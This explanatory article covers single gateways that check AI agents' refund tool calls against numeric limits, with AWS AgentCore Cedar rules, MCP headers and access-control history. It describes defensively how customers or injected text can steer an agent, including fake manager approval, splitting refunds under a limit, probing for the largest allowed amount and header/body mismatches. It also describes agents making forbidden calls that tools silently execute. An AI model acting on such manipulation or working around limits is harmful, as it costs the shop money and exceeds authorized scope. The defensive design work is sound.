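# Single gateways for consequential actions by AI agents, and the numeric limits they enforce

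## What the gateway is for

A gateway for AI agents is a service that checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. The agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools. It can read a customer's message, look up an order and write a reply. If its owner has connected it to the payment system, it can also issue refunds. Firms that allow this often use a single gateway to check every payment, along with changes to customer records and other actions that are hard to undo. The gateway compares the proposed action with fixed rules, then allows it, refuses it or holds it for a person to review. The best-known rule is a numeric limit, such as requiring an employee's approval for any refund above $500.

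Firms can already buy ready-made AI agents that process refunds. On 30 November 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that it was adding such agents to its customer-service product, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

Suppose an online shop limits its support agent to refunds of $500 per payment and $5,000 per day in total. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for $1,200 back. To pay the refund, the model produces a tool call, a structured request to run one function with named arguments. Here the function is `process_refund`, and the arguments are an order number and the amount 1200. Ordinary software around the model, called the orchestrator, receives the request and runs the function. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a vendor's account of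 its own gateway, starts from this arrangement, in which the language model has no direct effect on the outside world. The shop can therefore put a check in the conventional software that runs between the model's output and the payment.

Only consequential actions need the gateway's check. These are tool calls that move money, change records or have some other effect that is hard to undo. Looking up the order changes nothing, and at worst, a mistaken look-up usually has to be repeated. A false statement in a chat falls outside the definition, even if it proves expensive. Fortune (2025) recalled a chatbot at Air Canada that made up a refund policy. The chatbot paid out nothing, so a gateway on refund calls would have had nothing to inspect. Firms considering agents worry about false statements and harmful actions together. Sharon Goldman, then an AI reporter at *Fortune*, quoted one observer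 on companies' fear of "one incident of hallucination, paired with a disruptive or even destructive action".

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

The shop could write "never refund more than $500 without approval" into the prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The rule would then hold only if the model applied it correctly every time. The model will probably comply in most conversations, but it might apply the $500 limit separately to each item in a three-item order, or make an unwritten exception for breakage. Sometimes a model produces a harmful call with no apparent cause.

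The customer's words also reach the model through the same channel as the shop's rule. Suppose the message adds that a manager approved the full $1,200 by phone this morning. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) examines a similar case in a simulated airline, where a passenger lies about the circumstances to get a cancellation that the airline's policy forbids. The paper argues that a firmer prompt cannot help in that case, because the model already has the rule but has the facts wrong. A check against the booking records blocks the cancellation whatever the passenger writes.

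Prompt injection is the hostile version of the same problem. An attacker plants commands in a message, or in a document that a tool returns, and the model may carry them out, since language models do not reliably separate commands from data. AWS concludes that a firm should treat the model as an untrusted actor for security purposes. This is mostly a claim about where the control should sit, and it applies even to a model that behaves well nearly all the time. The model's own output might be wrong, so the model is a bad place to keep the only safeguard against it.

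A better model makes violations rarer, and a good model with a clear prompt may be enough for a shop with small refunds and few customers. But the shop then has no assurance that any particular refund follows the rule and, depending on how its tools work, may have no sign of which refunds broke it.

### Permissive tools and silent failures

None of these mistakes would cost the shop anything if `process_refund` itself rejected the $1,200, but often it does not. Reddy and colleagues use the term "policy-permissive" for a tool that executes any well-formed call, including calls that the firm's policy forbids. One of their examples is an airline's cancellation tool that checks only that the reservation exists before marking it as cancelled. It ignores the fare class, the insurance and any flights already taken. The equivalent refund tool would check only that the order exists and that the amount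 is a number, so it would pay the $1,200.

The tool then returns a success message. The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way, and a supervisor who later reads the transcript sees a polite conversation that ended well. Reddy and colleagues call this a silent failure. In their airline simulation, 78% of the failures they observed left the database wrong without any tool error. Engineers can program an agent to retry after an error, but a silent failure produces no error to trigger the retry. Running the agent several times and keeping the best result doesn't help either, because in live service the agent runs once, and its record doesn't show whether the run was good or bad.

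A self-enforcing tool checks each call against the firm's policy. The same family of simulations includes a retail cancellation tool that requires the order to be pending and the stated reason to be valid. If a call is forbidden, the tool returns an error and changes nothing. The agent can then propose a smaller amount or pass the customer to an employee.

If the shop has built its refund tool this way, a gateway that applies the same $500 rule repeats a check and adds little. Reddy and colleagues advise firms in that position to skip the extra check or put the policy directly into the tool. A shop that has only one refund tool and owns its code should probably fix the tool instead of adding a gateway. The case for a gateway grows with the number of tools. The same agent may also issue store credit and discounts, some tools may come from vendors whose code the shop cannot change, and a daily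 total may span several tools. AWS adds that checks inside the tools are sturdier than prompts, but auditors struggle to keep track of them when they are spread across many services.

### What an ordinary gateway overlooks

The shop very likely already has another kind of gateway, an API gateway, which is the entry point through which outside programs reach a firm's services. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of functions that one program offers to others.) Hayes and Downie (2026) explain in *Agent gateway*, an article for IBM, that an API gateway sends each request to the right service and verifies the sender's identity. API gateways typically also cap the number of requests per minute.

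The $1,200 refund would pass all of these checks. The agent has a valid login, the request goes to the correct address, and it may be the only refund request in that minute. A traffic limit counts each refund as one request, whether it is for $12 or $1,200.

Firms that use language models may also run an AI gateway, which handles requests to the models. It picks a model for each request and stores the credentials for the model suppliers. Any spending it tracks is the firm's bill for using the models and does not include money paid to customers.

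Hayes and Downie reserve the term "agent gateway" for a single control point between agents and everything they use, including tools, data and other agents. The functions they list include logging, routing, caps on the number of steps in a session and budget caps for each agent. To enforce the $500 rule, the gateway has to read the arguments of a call and decide based on their values. A product's label may not show whether it can do this. A gateway that only controls which agents may use which tools can grant or deny the support agent access to `process_refund`, but it cannot distinguish a $12 refund from a $1,200 one.

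### What goes into the decision

Reddy and colleagues write the check as a function of the proposed call and the state of the firm's records:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

A refund gateway usually needs a third result, the hold, which stores the request until a person approves or rejects it. For the customer with the coffee machine, the inputs are `process_refund`, the order number, the amount of 1200, and the shop's records of the order and of the day's refunds so far. The conversation is not an input, so the story about the manager may have swayed the model but cannot reach the function.

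Rules of this kind are deterministic, meaning that the same request and the same recorded facts always give the same answer. By contrast, when a firm has the model criticise its own work, or has a second model judge it, the result may differ each time. A firm can also filter the agent's final text for unsuitable content, but that does not stop a refund the agent issued earlier.

This scheme has a gap because the model writes the arguments. AWS separates arguments from facts such as a customer's membership tier, which arrive in a login token that the model cannot alter. If `process_refund` had an argument called `manager_approved`, the model could set it to "true" based on the customer's story, and a rule that relied on it would be no more reliable than an instruction in the prompt. The gateway has to look up the approval in a record that the agent cannot write to.

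A gateway can check amounts more safely than most other arguments in a call, because the number it compares with the limit is the number the payment system will pay. If the limit is $500, an agent can't get a larger refund by writing 499, because the system will then pay $499. This may be partly why numeric limits are so popular. The gateway can also check a refund's size from the call alone, whereas checking the reason for it means relying on someone's account of what happened to the product.

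### Older ideas behind the design

Computer security researchers had worked out most of this for human users by the mid-1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported that an expert panel considered the machines of the day unfit for this. The machines' controls could contain accidents and errors, but their designers had dismissed as unrealistic the idea that a user would deliberately try to seize control.

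This work produced the concept of the reference monitor, a component that decides whether to allow each attempt by a user or program to access information in the system. A sound reference monitor must run on every access, and the users it controls must be unable to tamper with it. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because a flaw in it can expose everything it protects.

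These conditions also apply to the shop. If the agent also holds a password for the payment system, the $500 limit covers only the refunds that go through the gateway. If the agent can edit the table that stores the limit, or delete entries from the day's total, it can exceed the limit. The gateway is also much smaller than the model, so an auditor can read a rule that permits amounts up to $500 and confirm that it is correct, which nobody can yet do for a language model's handling of an English sentence.

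Anderson also doubted that testing could replace such a design. Teams of specialists had been trying to break into existing systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. He argued that even a failed attempt would have proved little, because such tests can reveal flaws but cannot establish that none remain. The same reasoning applies to prompts. If a shop tries a thousand invented complaints on its agent and sees no refund above $500, a different complaint could still produce one.

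The panel also saw little chance of making a finished system secure by adding controls afterwards. A firm typically adds its gateway to a model that another company built, but the panel's conclusion has less force here because it feared users who could write programs and use them to change the operating system containing the controls. A support agent that can only issue tool calls cannot do this. If the shop also gives the agent a tool for running its own code on the same machines, the panel's concern applies in full.

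*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists complete mediation, the requirement that the monitor run on every access, as a design principle. This includes repeat requests, so approval of a refund in the morning does not cover another refund to the same customer that afternoon. The paper also lists fail-safe defaults, under which a system grants access only where something expressly permits it. Agent gateways apply this principle as default deny. If the shop connects a new store-credit tool next month, the agent cannot use it until somebody writes a rule that allows it.

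Access control has also long kept rules separate from the mechanism that applies them. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter on operating systems, separates the specification of who may do what from the reference monitor that enforces it. Agent gateways often split the mechanism in two. A policy engine (the policy decision point) evaluates the rules and returns a decision, and a component in the path of the call (the policy enforcement point) carries it out. Amazon's AgentCore gateway works this way. With this split, the shop can lower its limit from $500 to $400 without changing the code that handles payments. The split also adds a connection that can fail. If the enforcement point loses contact with the policy engine while the $1,200 request is waiting, it won't receive a decision, so the shop needs to decide beforehand whether such a request goes through or stops.

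## How a request passes through the gateway

The $1,200 refund for the coffee machine begins as a tool call in the orchestrator. When a shop uses a gateway, the orchestrator sends the call there instead of running `process_refund` itself. The gateway identifies the caller, checks the arguments, adds facts from the shop's records and passes the result to the policy engine. It then forwards the call to the payment system, refuses it or holds it for a person, and records the outcome.

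Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's collection of services for running agents, includes a gateway that follows most of these steps. The rule-checking feature is called Policy. AWS released a preview on 2 December 2025, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more* (2025), and announced general availability on 3 March 2026 in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026).

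Agents reach this gateway through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents find and call tools. The toolbox endpoint in Microsoft's Foundry service is a comparable product that uses the same standard. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the standard's July revision, quotes a Microsoft vice president describing the toolbox as a single endpoint with central governance, identity and monitoring. The description does not specify whether a toolbox rule can compare a refund's amount with a limit, so a shop would have to check before relying on it.

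### Identifying the caller and reading the call

Before requesting a refund, the agent asks the gateway which tools it can use. AWS explains that AgentCore omits tools that the rules would refuse in every case, so the model has no reason to try them. `process_refund` stays on the list because the rules permit some refunds. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* warns that a call to a listed tool may still fail.

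The orchestrator attaches a login token to each call. The shop's identity provider issues the token. The token's contents, called claims, typically include an ID, a username and a role. If the token is missing or invalid, the gateway rejects the request before evaluating any rule, according to AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

The shop has to decide whose identity the token carries. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* lists failing to pass on the user's identity as a common mistake, because every call then runs with the agent's own permissions. If the shop's token identifies only the support agent, a conversation with one customer could lead to a refund on another customer's order, and a rule that checks the caller would not catch it.

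The arguments come next, in this case an order number and the amount 1200. Every MCP tool publishes a schema that lists its arguments and their types. A gateway can compare the call with the schema and reject the call if the amount is missing or reads "twelve hundred". According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, AgentCore also turns the tools' schemas into a schema for rules, so a rule with a misspelled argument fails when the shop tries to save it. AWS documents this check for rules but not for calls, so a shop should send a few malformed calls to confirm that they fail too.

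### Adding facts the model did not write

The model wrote the order number and the amount, but a rule may also need a fact that the model should not supply, such as whether the fraud team has frozen the customer's account. AgentCore's policy engine cannot look this up, because its rules can use only information that arrives with the request.

AWS fills the gap with a request interceptor, a small program that runs before the rules and can change the request. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a reprint of an AWS walkthrough, gives the example of an insurer that bars users in the European Union from reading individual claims. The interceptor looks up the user's location and writes it into the call's arguments, where a rule tests it. The shop could do the same with an argument called `account_status`, which the interceptor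 would set to "clear" or "frozen".

The interceptor puts a trusted fact, `account_status`, among arguments that the model wrote. Because rules can refer only to arguments in the tool's published schema, the tool presumably has to declare `account_status` there, and the model may then fill it in. The interceptor therefore has to overwrite the field on every call, even when its look-up finds nothing. The sample code in the walkthrough writes "UNKNOWN" for any user missing from its table. The shop's rules have to allow for that value, for example by forbidding refunds to any account not marked "clear", because a rule that forbids refunds only to "frozen" accounts would let an "UNKNOWN" account through.

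According to the walkthrough, evaluating the rules takes less than a millisecond, whereas an interceptor adds its own start-up and running time. The shop can change a rule with one request to AWS but has to redeploy the interceptor to change its code. AWS logs the rules' decisions automatically, but the interceptor's programmer has to write any logging of what the interceptor does. An auditor who reads only the rules could miss a mistake in the interceptor that makes every account look clear.

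### The authorization request

The gateway now assembles an authorization request, the question that it puts to the policy engine. It has four parts, which AWS's *Policy Overview* sets out for a smaller refund. For the coffee machine they would look like this:

| Part | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (who is asking) | The support agent's ID | The login token |
| Action (what it wants to do) | `process_refund` | The tool name in the call |
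| Resource (what it is acting on) | The shop's gateway | The gateway's own settings |
| Context (the details) | Order number, amount 1200, account status "clear" | The model's arguments and the interceptor |

The gateway attaches the token's other claims to the principal as tags, so a rule can also test the caller's username or role. The resource is the gateway itself, not the order or the payment account, so a rule that depends on the order has to read the order's details from the context.

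### Evaluating the rules

AgentCore's rules, which AWS calls policies, use Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access decisions. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* now recommends Dogwood, an extension that can also refer to earlier actions, but every valid Cedar rule still works. The shop's $500 limit could be this short:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___process_refund",
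  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

The first three conditions say which requests the rule covers: refunds through the shop's gateway by any caller with a valid token. The last line contains the limit. In a working rule, the gateway's full AWS identifier would replace `shop-gateway`. The example also assumes that refunds are in whole dollars and that the tool requires an amount. A second rule blocks refunds to accounts that the fraud team has not cleared:

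```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when { context.input.account_status != "clear" };
```

Cedar combines such rules by a fixed procedure, which AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes:

1. If any forbid rule matches the request, the answer is deny.
2. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, the answer is allow.
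3. If nothing matches, the answer is deny.

The customer with the coffee machine has a clear account, so the forbid rule does not match. The permit rule does not match either, because 1200 is more than 500. The request therefore fails at the third step. A $450 refund to the same customer would pass at the second step. A $450 refund to a frozen account would match both rules and fail at the first step, because one forbid rule overrides any number of permit rules. The order of the rules makes no difference.

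A shop that thinks of each rule as a separate barrier can get its limit wrong under this procedure, because adding a permit rule can only widen access. The insurer in the AWS walkthrough starts with a broad permit rule that lets every logged-in user call every tool, then adds forbid rules for the exceptions. If the shop copied that broad rule and added the $500 permit rule above, the $1,200 refund would go through because it would match the broad rule. The shop would have to write its limit as a forbid rule for amounts above $500. The limit would then hold even if a colleague later added a careless permit rule.

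The broad permit rule also removes default deny for any tool the shop connects later. A cautious shop would permit each tool separately and forbid refunds above the limit. The two rules overlap, but each guards against a mistake in the other.

### Forwarding, refusing and recording

The gateway acts on the decision only if the shop has turned enforcement on. AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* defines two modes, `LOG_ONLY` and `ENFORCE`. In `LOG_ONLY` mode, the policy engine records that it would have blocked the $1,200 refund, but the gateway forwards the call anyway. AWS recommends starting in this mode to find rules that would block legitimate work, but the rules won't stop any refunds until the shop switches to `ENFORCE`.

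When enforcement is on and Cedar allows the request, the gateway calls the refund tool and returns the result to the agent. A second interceptor can remove personal data from the result before the agent receives it. Cedar can only allow or deny a request, so holding one requires a separate workflow that stores it and sends it to a person for a decision.

When AgentCore denies a refund, the refund tool never receives the call. The agent gets an ordinary tool result with the field `isError` set to true and a short text, which in AWS's sample ends with the reason "No policy applies to the request (denied by default)". The model can read this and continue the conversation. But the text doesn't mention the amount or the limit, and the agent would get the same reason if the shop had never permitted refunds. The model might therefore retry the same refund, tell the customer that the shop doesn't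 give refunds, or try smaller amounts until one works.

A structured reason would give the agent more information to act on. The gateway could return a fixed code such as `AMOUNT_ABOVE_LIMIT`, along with the limit and the next permitted step, such as requesting an employee's approval. The agent could then tell the customer that someone will review the claim. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already handles some technical errors this way. Under MCP's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server that does not support the caller's version of the protocol returns a specific error with a list of the versions it does support. The calling software can then pick one and try again without needing a language model to interpret the problem.

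The shop could produce such a message in AgentCore's interceptor, which in AWS's walkthrough returns its own error when a caller may not use a tool. However, the shop would then have to keep the $500 figure the same in both the interceptor and the rule. A detailed reason also gives the agent, and any customer manipulating it, the largest amount that will pass. The agent could then request three refunds of $400, which a limit on single actions would not stop.

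Finally, the gateway records its decision. AgentCore can log every allow and deny with the details of the request, but only after the shop turns on log delivery. The shop needs records of allowed refunds at least as much as records of refused ones, because the allowed ones cost money. The gateway's log shows that it let a refund through, and the payment system's records show whether the money moved, so the shop needs a way to match the two. Körbächer (2026) explains in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* that MCP now has fixed names for tracing identifiers, which a firm can use to follow one tool call through the gateway and into the services behind it.

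### Making the gateway the only route

A gateway governs only the traffic sent through it, and refunds that the agent makes by another route don't appear in its log. The shop can close other routes by controlling credentials and network connections and keeping an inventory of its tools.

Most importantly, the shop should store the password or key for the payment system where only the gateway can use it, and give the orchestrator a token that works only at the gateway. In AgentCore, the gateway has its own AWS identity, called the execution role. According to AWS's *AgentCore Gateway and Policy in AgentCore IAM Permissions*, this role has permission to call the tools and read the stored secrets. If a customer's message leads the model to contact the payment provider directly, the model has no key to present.

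AWS uses a separate role for creating and editing rules, and the agent must not have it. The execution role needs permission to consult the policy engine. Without that permission the gateway denies every call, so a mistake in this setting blocks legitimate refunds but does not allow forbidden ones. One version of this mistake causes failures only when the shop switches from `LOG_ONLY` mode to enforcement.

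If the gateway passes a user's original token to every tool behind it, an attacker who takes over one tool can use that token at the others. In AWS's walkthrough, the interceptor avoids this by exchanging the token for short-lived credentials with narrower permissions.

Network rules provide a second barrier in case a key leaks. AWS has supported private networks for all AgentCore services since October 2025, according to its *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2025), and a firm can also restrict which networks may call the gateway. These settings protect the route from the agent to the gateway, but the shop still has to configure its refund service to accept connections only from the gateway. If an outside company runs the payment system, the shop can restrict where requests come from only as far as that company allows.

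Both measures depend on the shop knowing which tools can move money. An inventory should include tools with less obvious names than `process_refund`, such as those that issue store credit, create discount codes or send replacement goods. General-purpose tools are easier to miss. One example in the MCP specification is `execute_sql`, which runs any database query. An agent with a tool like that and write access to the database could raise a customer's credit balance without requesting a refund.

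Körbächer's checklist for the new MCP revision also starts with an inventory of MCP endpoints, though mainly to plan server capacity. That inventory would miss an old script that contains a payment key and does not use MCP. The shop can find such scripts by listing every key the payment system has issued. It should repeat this check because firms add tools over time. AWS advises reviewing tool permissions every quarter.

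Even within MCP, AgentCore's rules apply only to tools. The gateway always allows requests for the other things an MCP server can offer, such as documents and ready-made prompts. Reading a document does not make a payment, so the $500 limit is unaffected, but a shop cannot use these rules to keep the agent from reading a confidential file that a server offers as a document.

### What a gateway can read from the headers

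An MCP request over the web is an HTTP message, which has a body and a set of headers. The headers are short labelled lines that network equipment can read without opening the body. Before the revision of 28 July 2026, the name of the tool appeared only in the body. A gateway had to decrypt the message and parse all of it to learn that the agent wanted a refund, a difficulty that Model Context Protocol gives as a reason for the change. Callers now have to repeat the method and the tool name in two headers:

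```
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: process_refund
```

Ordinary network equipment can now read these lines to block a tool or count how often each caller uses it. Körbächer gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer organisation to ten database queries per minute. In most cases he had seen, firms never wrote such rules, because inspecting message bodies was resource-intensive and unreliable.

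Neither of these headers contains the amount. A tool's creator can mark an argument so that callers copy it into its own header, and the refund would then arrive with a line such as `Mcp-Param-Amount: 1200`. The standard allows this only for text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, so it would not work for a tool that accepts dollar amounts with decimals.

The same caller writes the header and the body, and the two may not match. If a faulty or hostile program puts 12 in the header and 1200 in the body, a gateway that reads only the header would pass the request, and the refund tool would pay $1,200. The new specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the header and reject a mismatch. Earlier versions of MCP had no such requirement, so the specification advises gateways that base their rules on headers to reject any request that declares an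 older version or no version.

Körbächer shows how to write this version check for agentgateway, another gateway program, and describes the rule as an illustration. His sample applies the check only to requests with a European region in their headers and sends all others to a default route without it. That may be acceptable for directing traffic between data centres, but a shop that used headers to limit refunds would need the check on every route.

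AgentCore can use the new revision once a customer enables it, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How AgentCore Gateway supports the MCP 2026-07-28 spec* (2026). Its refund rules do not depend on the new headers, because the gateway builds the context from the arguments in the request body. This is safer for a limit on money, because the refund tool also reads the amount from the body.

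## Defining a limit on a single action

The $500 rule is a per-action limit, which caps how much the agent can pay in one action. If a manager wrote it as "refunds up to $500", an employee who found that unclear could ask what it meant. A policy engine can only compare the values it receives, so whoever writes the rule has to settle the details beforehand.

### What "up to $500" leaves open

Suppose a customer returns a coffee grinder that cost $480. She also paid $38.40 in tax and $15 for shipping, so her full refund is $533.40. The refund is within the limit if only the price of the goods counts, but over it if tax and shipping count too. Limiting the total is safer because that is the amount that leaves the shop's account. If the rule limited only the goods, the model could get a larger refund through by listing part of it as shipping.

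The request may not state a currency either. AWS tests one sample rule with a refund call that contains an order number, an amount of 750 and a reason. That is enough for a shop that sells only in dollars, but in a shop that also sells abroad, the condition `amount <= 500` would permit a refund of 500 Kuwaiti dinars (well over $1,000) and block one of 600 yen (a few dollars). The shop can set a separate limit for each currency it accepts and refuse refunds in any other. It should take the currency from the order's record rather than from the model, which might label a dinar refund as yen and get the wrong limit.

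The limit also depends on who requests the action. The refund rule in AWS's guide to Cedar applies only to a user whose username is John. A rule can instead test the role in the login token, so that the support agent can refund up to $500 while an agent working for a supervisor can refund up to $2,500. Using roles also avoids passing on permissions by accident when a username is reused. If John leaves and the shop gives his username to a new employee, that employee inherits every permission attached to it, according to Cedar's documentation on data types.

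`amount <= 500` applies to each request separately, so three $400 refunds for the same coffee machine would all pass. To enforce a limit per order, the gateway needs a record of what the shop has already refunded for that order.

### Whether $500 itself passes

AWS's guide states the requirement as "$500 or less" but writes the condition as `context.input.amount < 500`, so the gateway would wrongly refuse a refund of exactly $500. Another AWS page states the requirement as "less than $500", so the same condition is correct there. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* correctly turns "$2,500 or less" into `<= 2500`.

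The mistake has little effect, since it changes the result only for refunds of exactly $500. It is easy to miss because test refunds of $499 and $501 give the same results under both versions. chaosreload's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy 实战* (2026), a practitioner's lab exercise in Chinese, tested a "less than 1000" rule and found that it allowed a refund of $999.99 but not one of $1,000. The shop should likewise test $499.99, $500.00 and $500.01.

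Boundaries need more care where two rules meet. The consultancy Xebia describes an expenses agent with separate tools for small, medium and large claims. Its rules permit the small-claims tool for amounts below $50 and forbid it for amounts of $50 or more, so every amount falls under one rule or the other. If the coffee shop's gateway permitted refunds below $500 and sent those above $500 to an employee, a refund of exactly $500 would fit neither rule, and the gateway would refuse it without sending it to an employee.

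### Whole cents and decimals

The rule `amount <= 500` works only if the refund tool counts in whole numbers. In Cedar, an amount can be a Long, which is a whole number, or a decimal, which has up to four digits after the point. Cedar does not support floating-point numbers, according to AWS's *Limitations*. Most programming languages use floating-point numbers for fractions, and rounding errors can make 0.1 plus 0.2 equal 0.30000000000000004.

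AgentCore chooses between the two types according to the tool's schema. AWS maps an argument declared as `integer` to a Long and one declared as `number` to a decimal. In Cedar, the symbols `<` and `<=` work only on Longs. For a decimal, the shop would have to write its limit like this:

```
context.input.amount.lessThanOrEqual(decimal("500.0"))
```

Even `decimal("500")` is an error, because Cedar requires a decimal point with a digit on each side.

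The same strictness can cause errors when a request arrives. chaosreload declared the refund amount as a `number` and sent the same amount in three forms. The request with `500.0` passed, but the ones with `500` and `"500"` produced evaluation errors. Tool calls use JSON, a text format in which a program may write the amount with or without the decimal point. JavaScript, for example, writes 500.0 as 500. Refunds of $499.99 could therefore work while refunds of $500 fail. The test dates from March 2026, so AWS may have changed this since.

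Cedar ignores any rule that produces an error while it evaluates a request. An error in a permit rule therefore blocks the refund if no other rule permits it, while an error in a forbid rule can let the refund through. Suppose the shop permits all refunds and then forbids those above $500, using a decimal comparison. A request for `1200.0` would match the forbid rule and fail. A request for `1200` would cause an error in the forbid rule, and by Cedar's documented behaviour the broad permit rule would then allow the refund. The shop should test this case, since AgentCore might instead refuse any request that causes an error. It should also put the limit in the permit rule, so that an error blocks the refund.

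Most of these problems disappear if the tool takes whole cents. A $500 limit becomes `50000`, the ordinary symbols work, and Cedar can add and subtract the amounts, which it cannot do with decimals. Units can still be mixed up, because the gateway compares amounts in whatever units the tool declares, as AWS points out. A rule with `500` sets a limit of $5 if the tool counts in cents, and a rule with `50000` sets a limit of $50,000 if it counts in dollars. A name such as `amount_cents` makes the unit clear to the model and the person writing the rule.

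Cedar's decimal type would be precise enough for most currencies, but not for bitcoin, which has eight decimal places. A model that offers a customer a refund of a third of $100 might also write 33.33333, which has too many decimal places for the type.

### Missing and negative amounts

A rule that limits refunds should require an amount above zero as well as set a maximum. In chaosreload's test, a refund of −$100 passed the "less than 1000" rule. The effect would depend on the payment system, which might reject the request or charge the customer $100. A negative refund could also reduce the shop's record of what it has paid back, which would make room for a larger refund later.

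A missing amount is more dangerous if the tool treats it as a request to refund the whole order. Cedar's `has` operator tests whether a field is present before a rule tries to read it. A forbid rule can combine these checks:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Payments___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
unless {
  context.input has amount_cents &&
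  context.input.amount_cents > 0 &&
  context.input.amount_cents <= 50000 &&
  context.input has currency &&
  context.input.currency == "USD"
};
```

This rule blocks a refund unless every condition holds. If the amount is missing, the first condition is false and Cedar stops before trying to read the amount, so there is no error. The shop still needs its permit rule.

### What the agent claims and what the records show

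All the checks so far apply to a number the model wrote. Suppose a customer who paid $60 for a kettle talks the agent into a $450 refund. The amount is positive, in dollars and below the limit, so the gateway lets it through. The limit caps the loss but doesn't prevent a refund the customer wasn't owed.

The order number, the amount and the reason for the refund are all claims by the agent. The shop's records show how much the customer paid, how they paid, and how much the shop has already refunded. Reddy and colleagues call a rule "state-decidable" if a program can settle it from the call and the current records. "No more than the customer paid" is state-decidable, but "only if the machine arrived broken" is not unless an employee inspects the machine and records the result. One of their airline checks compares the bag charges that the agent proposes with the allowance for the passenger's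 cabin and membership level, so the agent cannot give away free bags by misstating the allowance.

For refunds, the stronger rule is:

refund ≤ min(*L*, *P* − *R*)

*L* is the limit, *P* is the amount the customer paid for the order, and *R* is the total of earlier refunds on that order. The refund may not exceed min(*L*, *P* − *R*), the smaller of the limit and the amount not yet refunded. This stops the $450 refund on the kettle, because min(500, 60 − 0) is 60. It also stops the agent from refunding an order again after a full refund, because *P* − *R* is then zero.

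The formula still treats $500 as a limit on each request. If the shop wants it to cover the whole order, it has to subtract the earlier refunds from the limit as well:

refund ≤ min(*L*, *P*) − *R*

The table applies the three rules to four requests, with a limit of $500. The figure in brackets is the largest refund the rule allows.

| Request | Paid | Already refunded | Requested | Limit only | min(*L*, *P* − *R*) | min(*L*, *P*) − *R* |
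|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine, in full | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 | Stop ($500) | Stop ($500) | Stop ($500) |
| Kettle | $60 | $0 | $450 | Allow ($500) | Stop ($60) | Stop ($60) |
| Order with one earlier refund | $620 | $400 | $300 | Allow ($500) | Stop ($220) | Stop ($100) |
| Coffee machine, third part-refund | $1,200 | $800 | $400 | Allow ($500) | Allow ($400) | Stop ($0) |

In the last row, the agent has split the $1,200 refund into three parts. Each part is below $500 and the total does not exceed the price, so the middle formula allows the split and only the per-order version stops it. Unless the shop leaves employee-approved refunds out of *R*, the per-order version counts them too, so one approved refund of $500 would send every later refund on the order to a person.

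### Getting the recorded amounts into the rule

*P* and *R* have to come from the shop's records and not from the model. In AgentCore, the interceptor would look up both figures and add them to the request. The condition would then be:

```
context.input.amount_cents <= 50000 &&
context.input.amount_cents <=
  context.input.paid_cents - context.input.refunded_cents
```

Cedar has no operator for the smaller of two numbers, but requiring both comparisons has the same effect. As with `account_status`, the interceptor must overwrite `paid_cents` and `refunded_cents` on every call. If it cannot find the order, it can set `paid_cents` to zero, which blocks every refund. Setting `refunded_cents` to zero would be a mistake, because it would make the full price refundable again.

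The subtraction uses only trusted figures, so the amount a model requests cannot cause an error in it. The shop could instead have written a forbid rule that added the requested amount to the earlier refunds and compared the sum with the price. If a model then requested the largest whole number that Cedar can store, about 92 quadrillion dollars, any earlier refund would make the sum too large, and Cedar would ignore the forbid rule because of the error. The advantage of subtraction is small, since a payment system is unlikely to pay out that much.

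Some systems keep trusted facts separate from the model's arguments. Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes a setup for AWS's Strands software that puts the tool's arguments in `context.input` and details such as the caller's role and the number of calls in `context.session`. Anyone reading a rule can then tell which values the model supplied, whereas AgentCore's rules do not show this.

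Dogwood's conditions on earlier actions cannot supply *R* either. AWS says they cover only the current session, so they would leave out a refund that an employee issued last week.

### Where the money goes

Neither the $500 limit nor the formula would stop a refund of the right size from going to the wrong person. For example, someone who has broken into a customer's account might return a $300 order and ask for the money on a different card.

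*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule on where refunds can go in a simulated shop. Refunds must go to the order's original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. In one conversation, a customer returns a $989.70 tablet from an order paid for with a gift card and asks for the refund on a Mastercard. The agent agrees and proposes that refund. The gate removes the call and sends back a message stating the permitted destination. The customer reluctantly accepts the gift card, and the agent's second call passes.

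The Mastercard was on the customer's profile, so checking ownership alone would have allowed the refund. The gate had to compare the card with the order's payment history. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes a simpler condition that requires the payment method to be `"credit-card"`. Applied to refunds, it would allow one to the Mastercard, because it checks the type of payment and not the particular card. A shop may be able to avoid the problem by removing the destination from the refund tool's arguments and having the tool always refund the original payment method.

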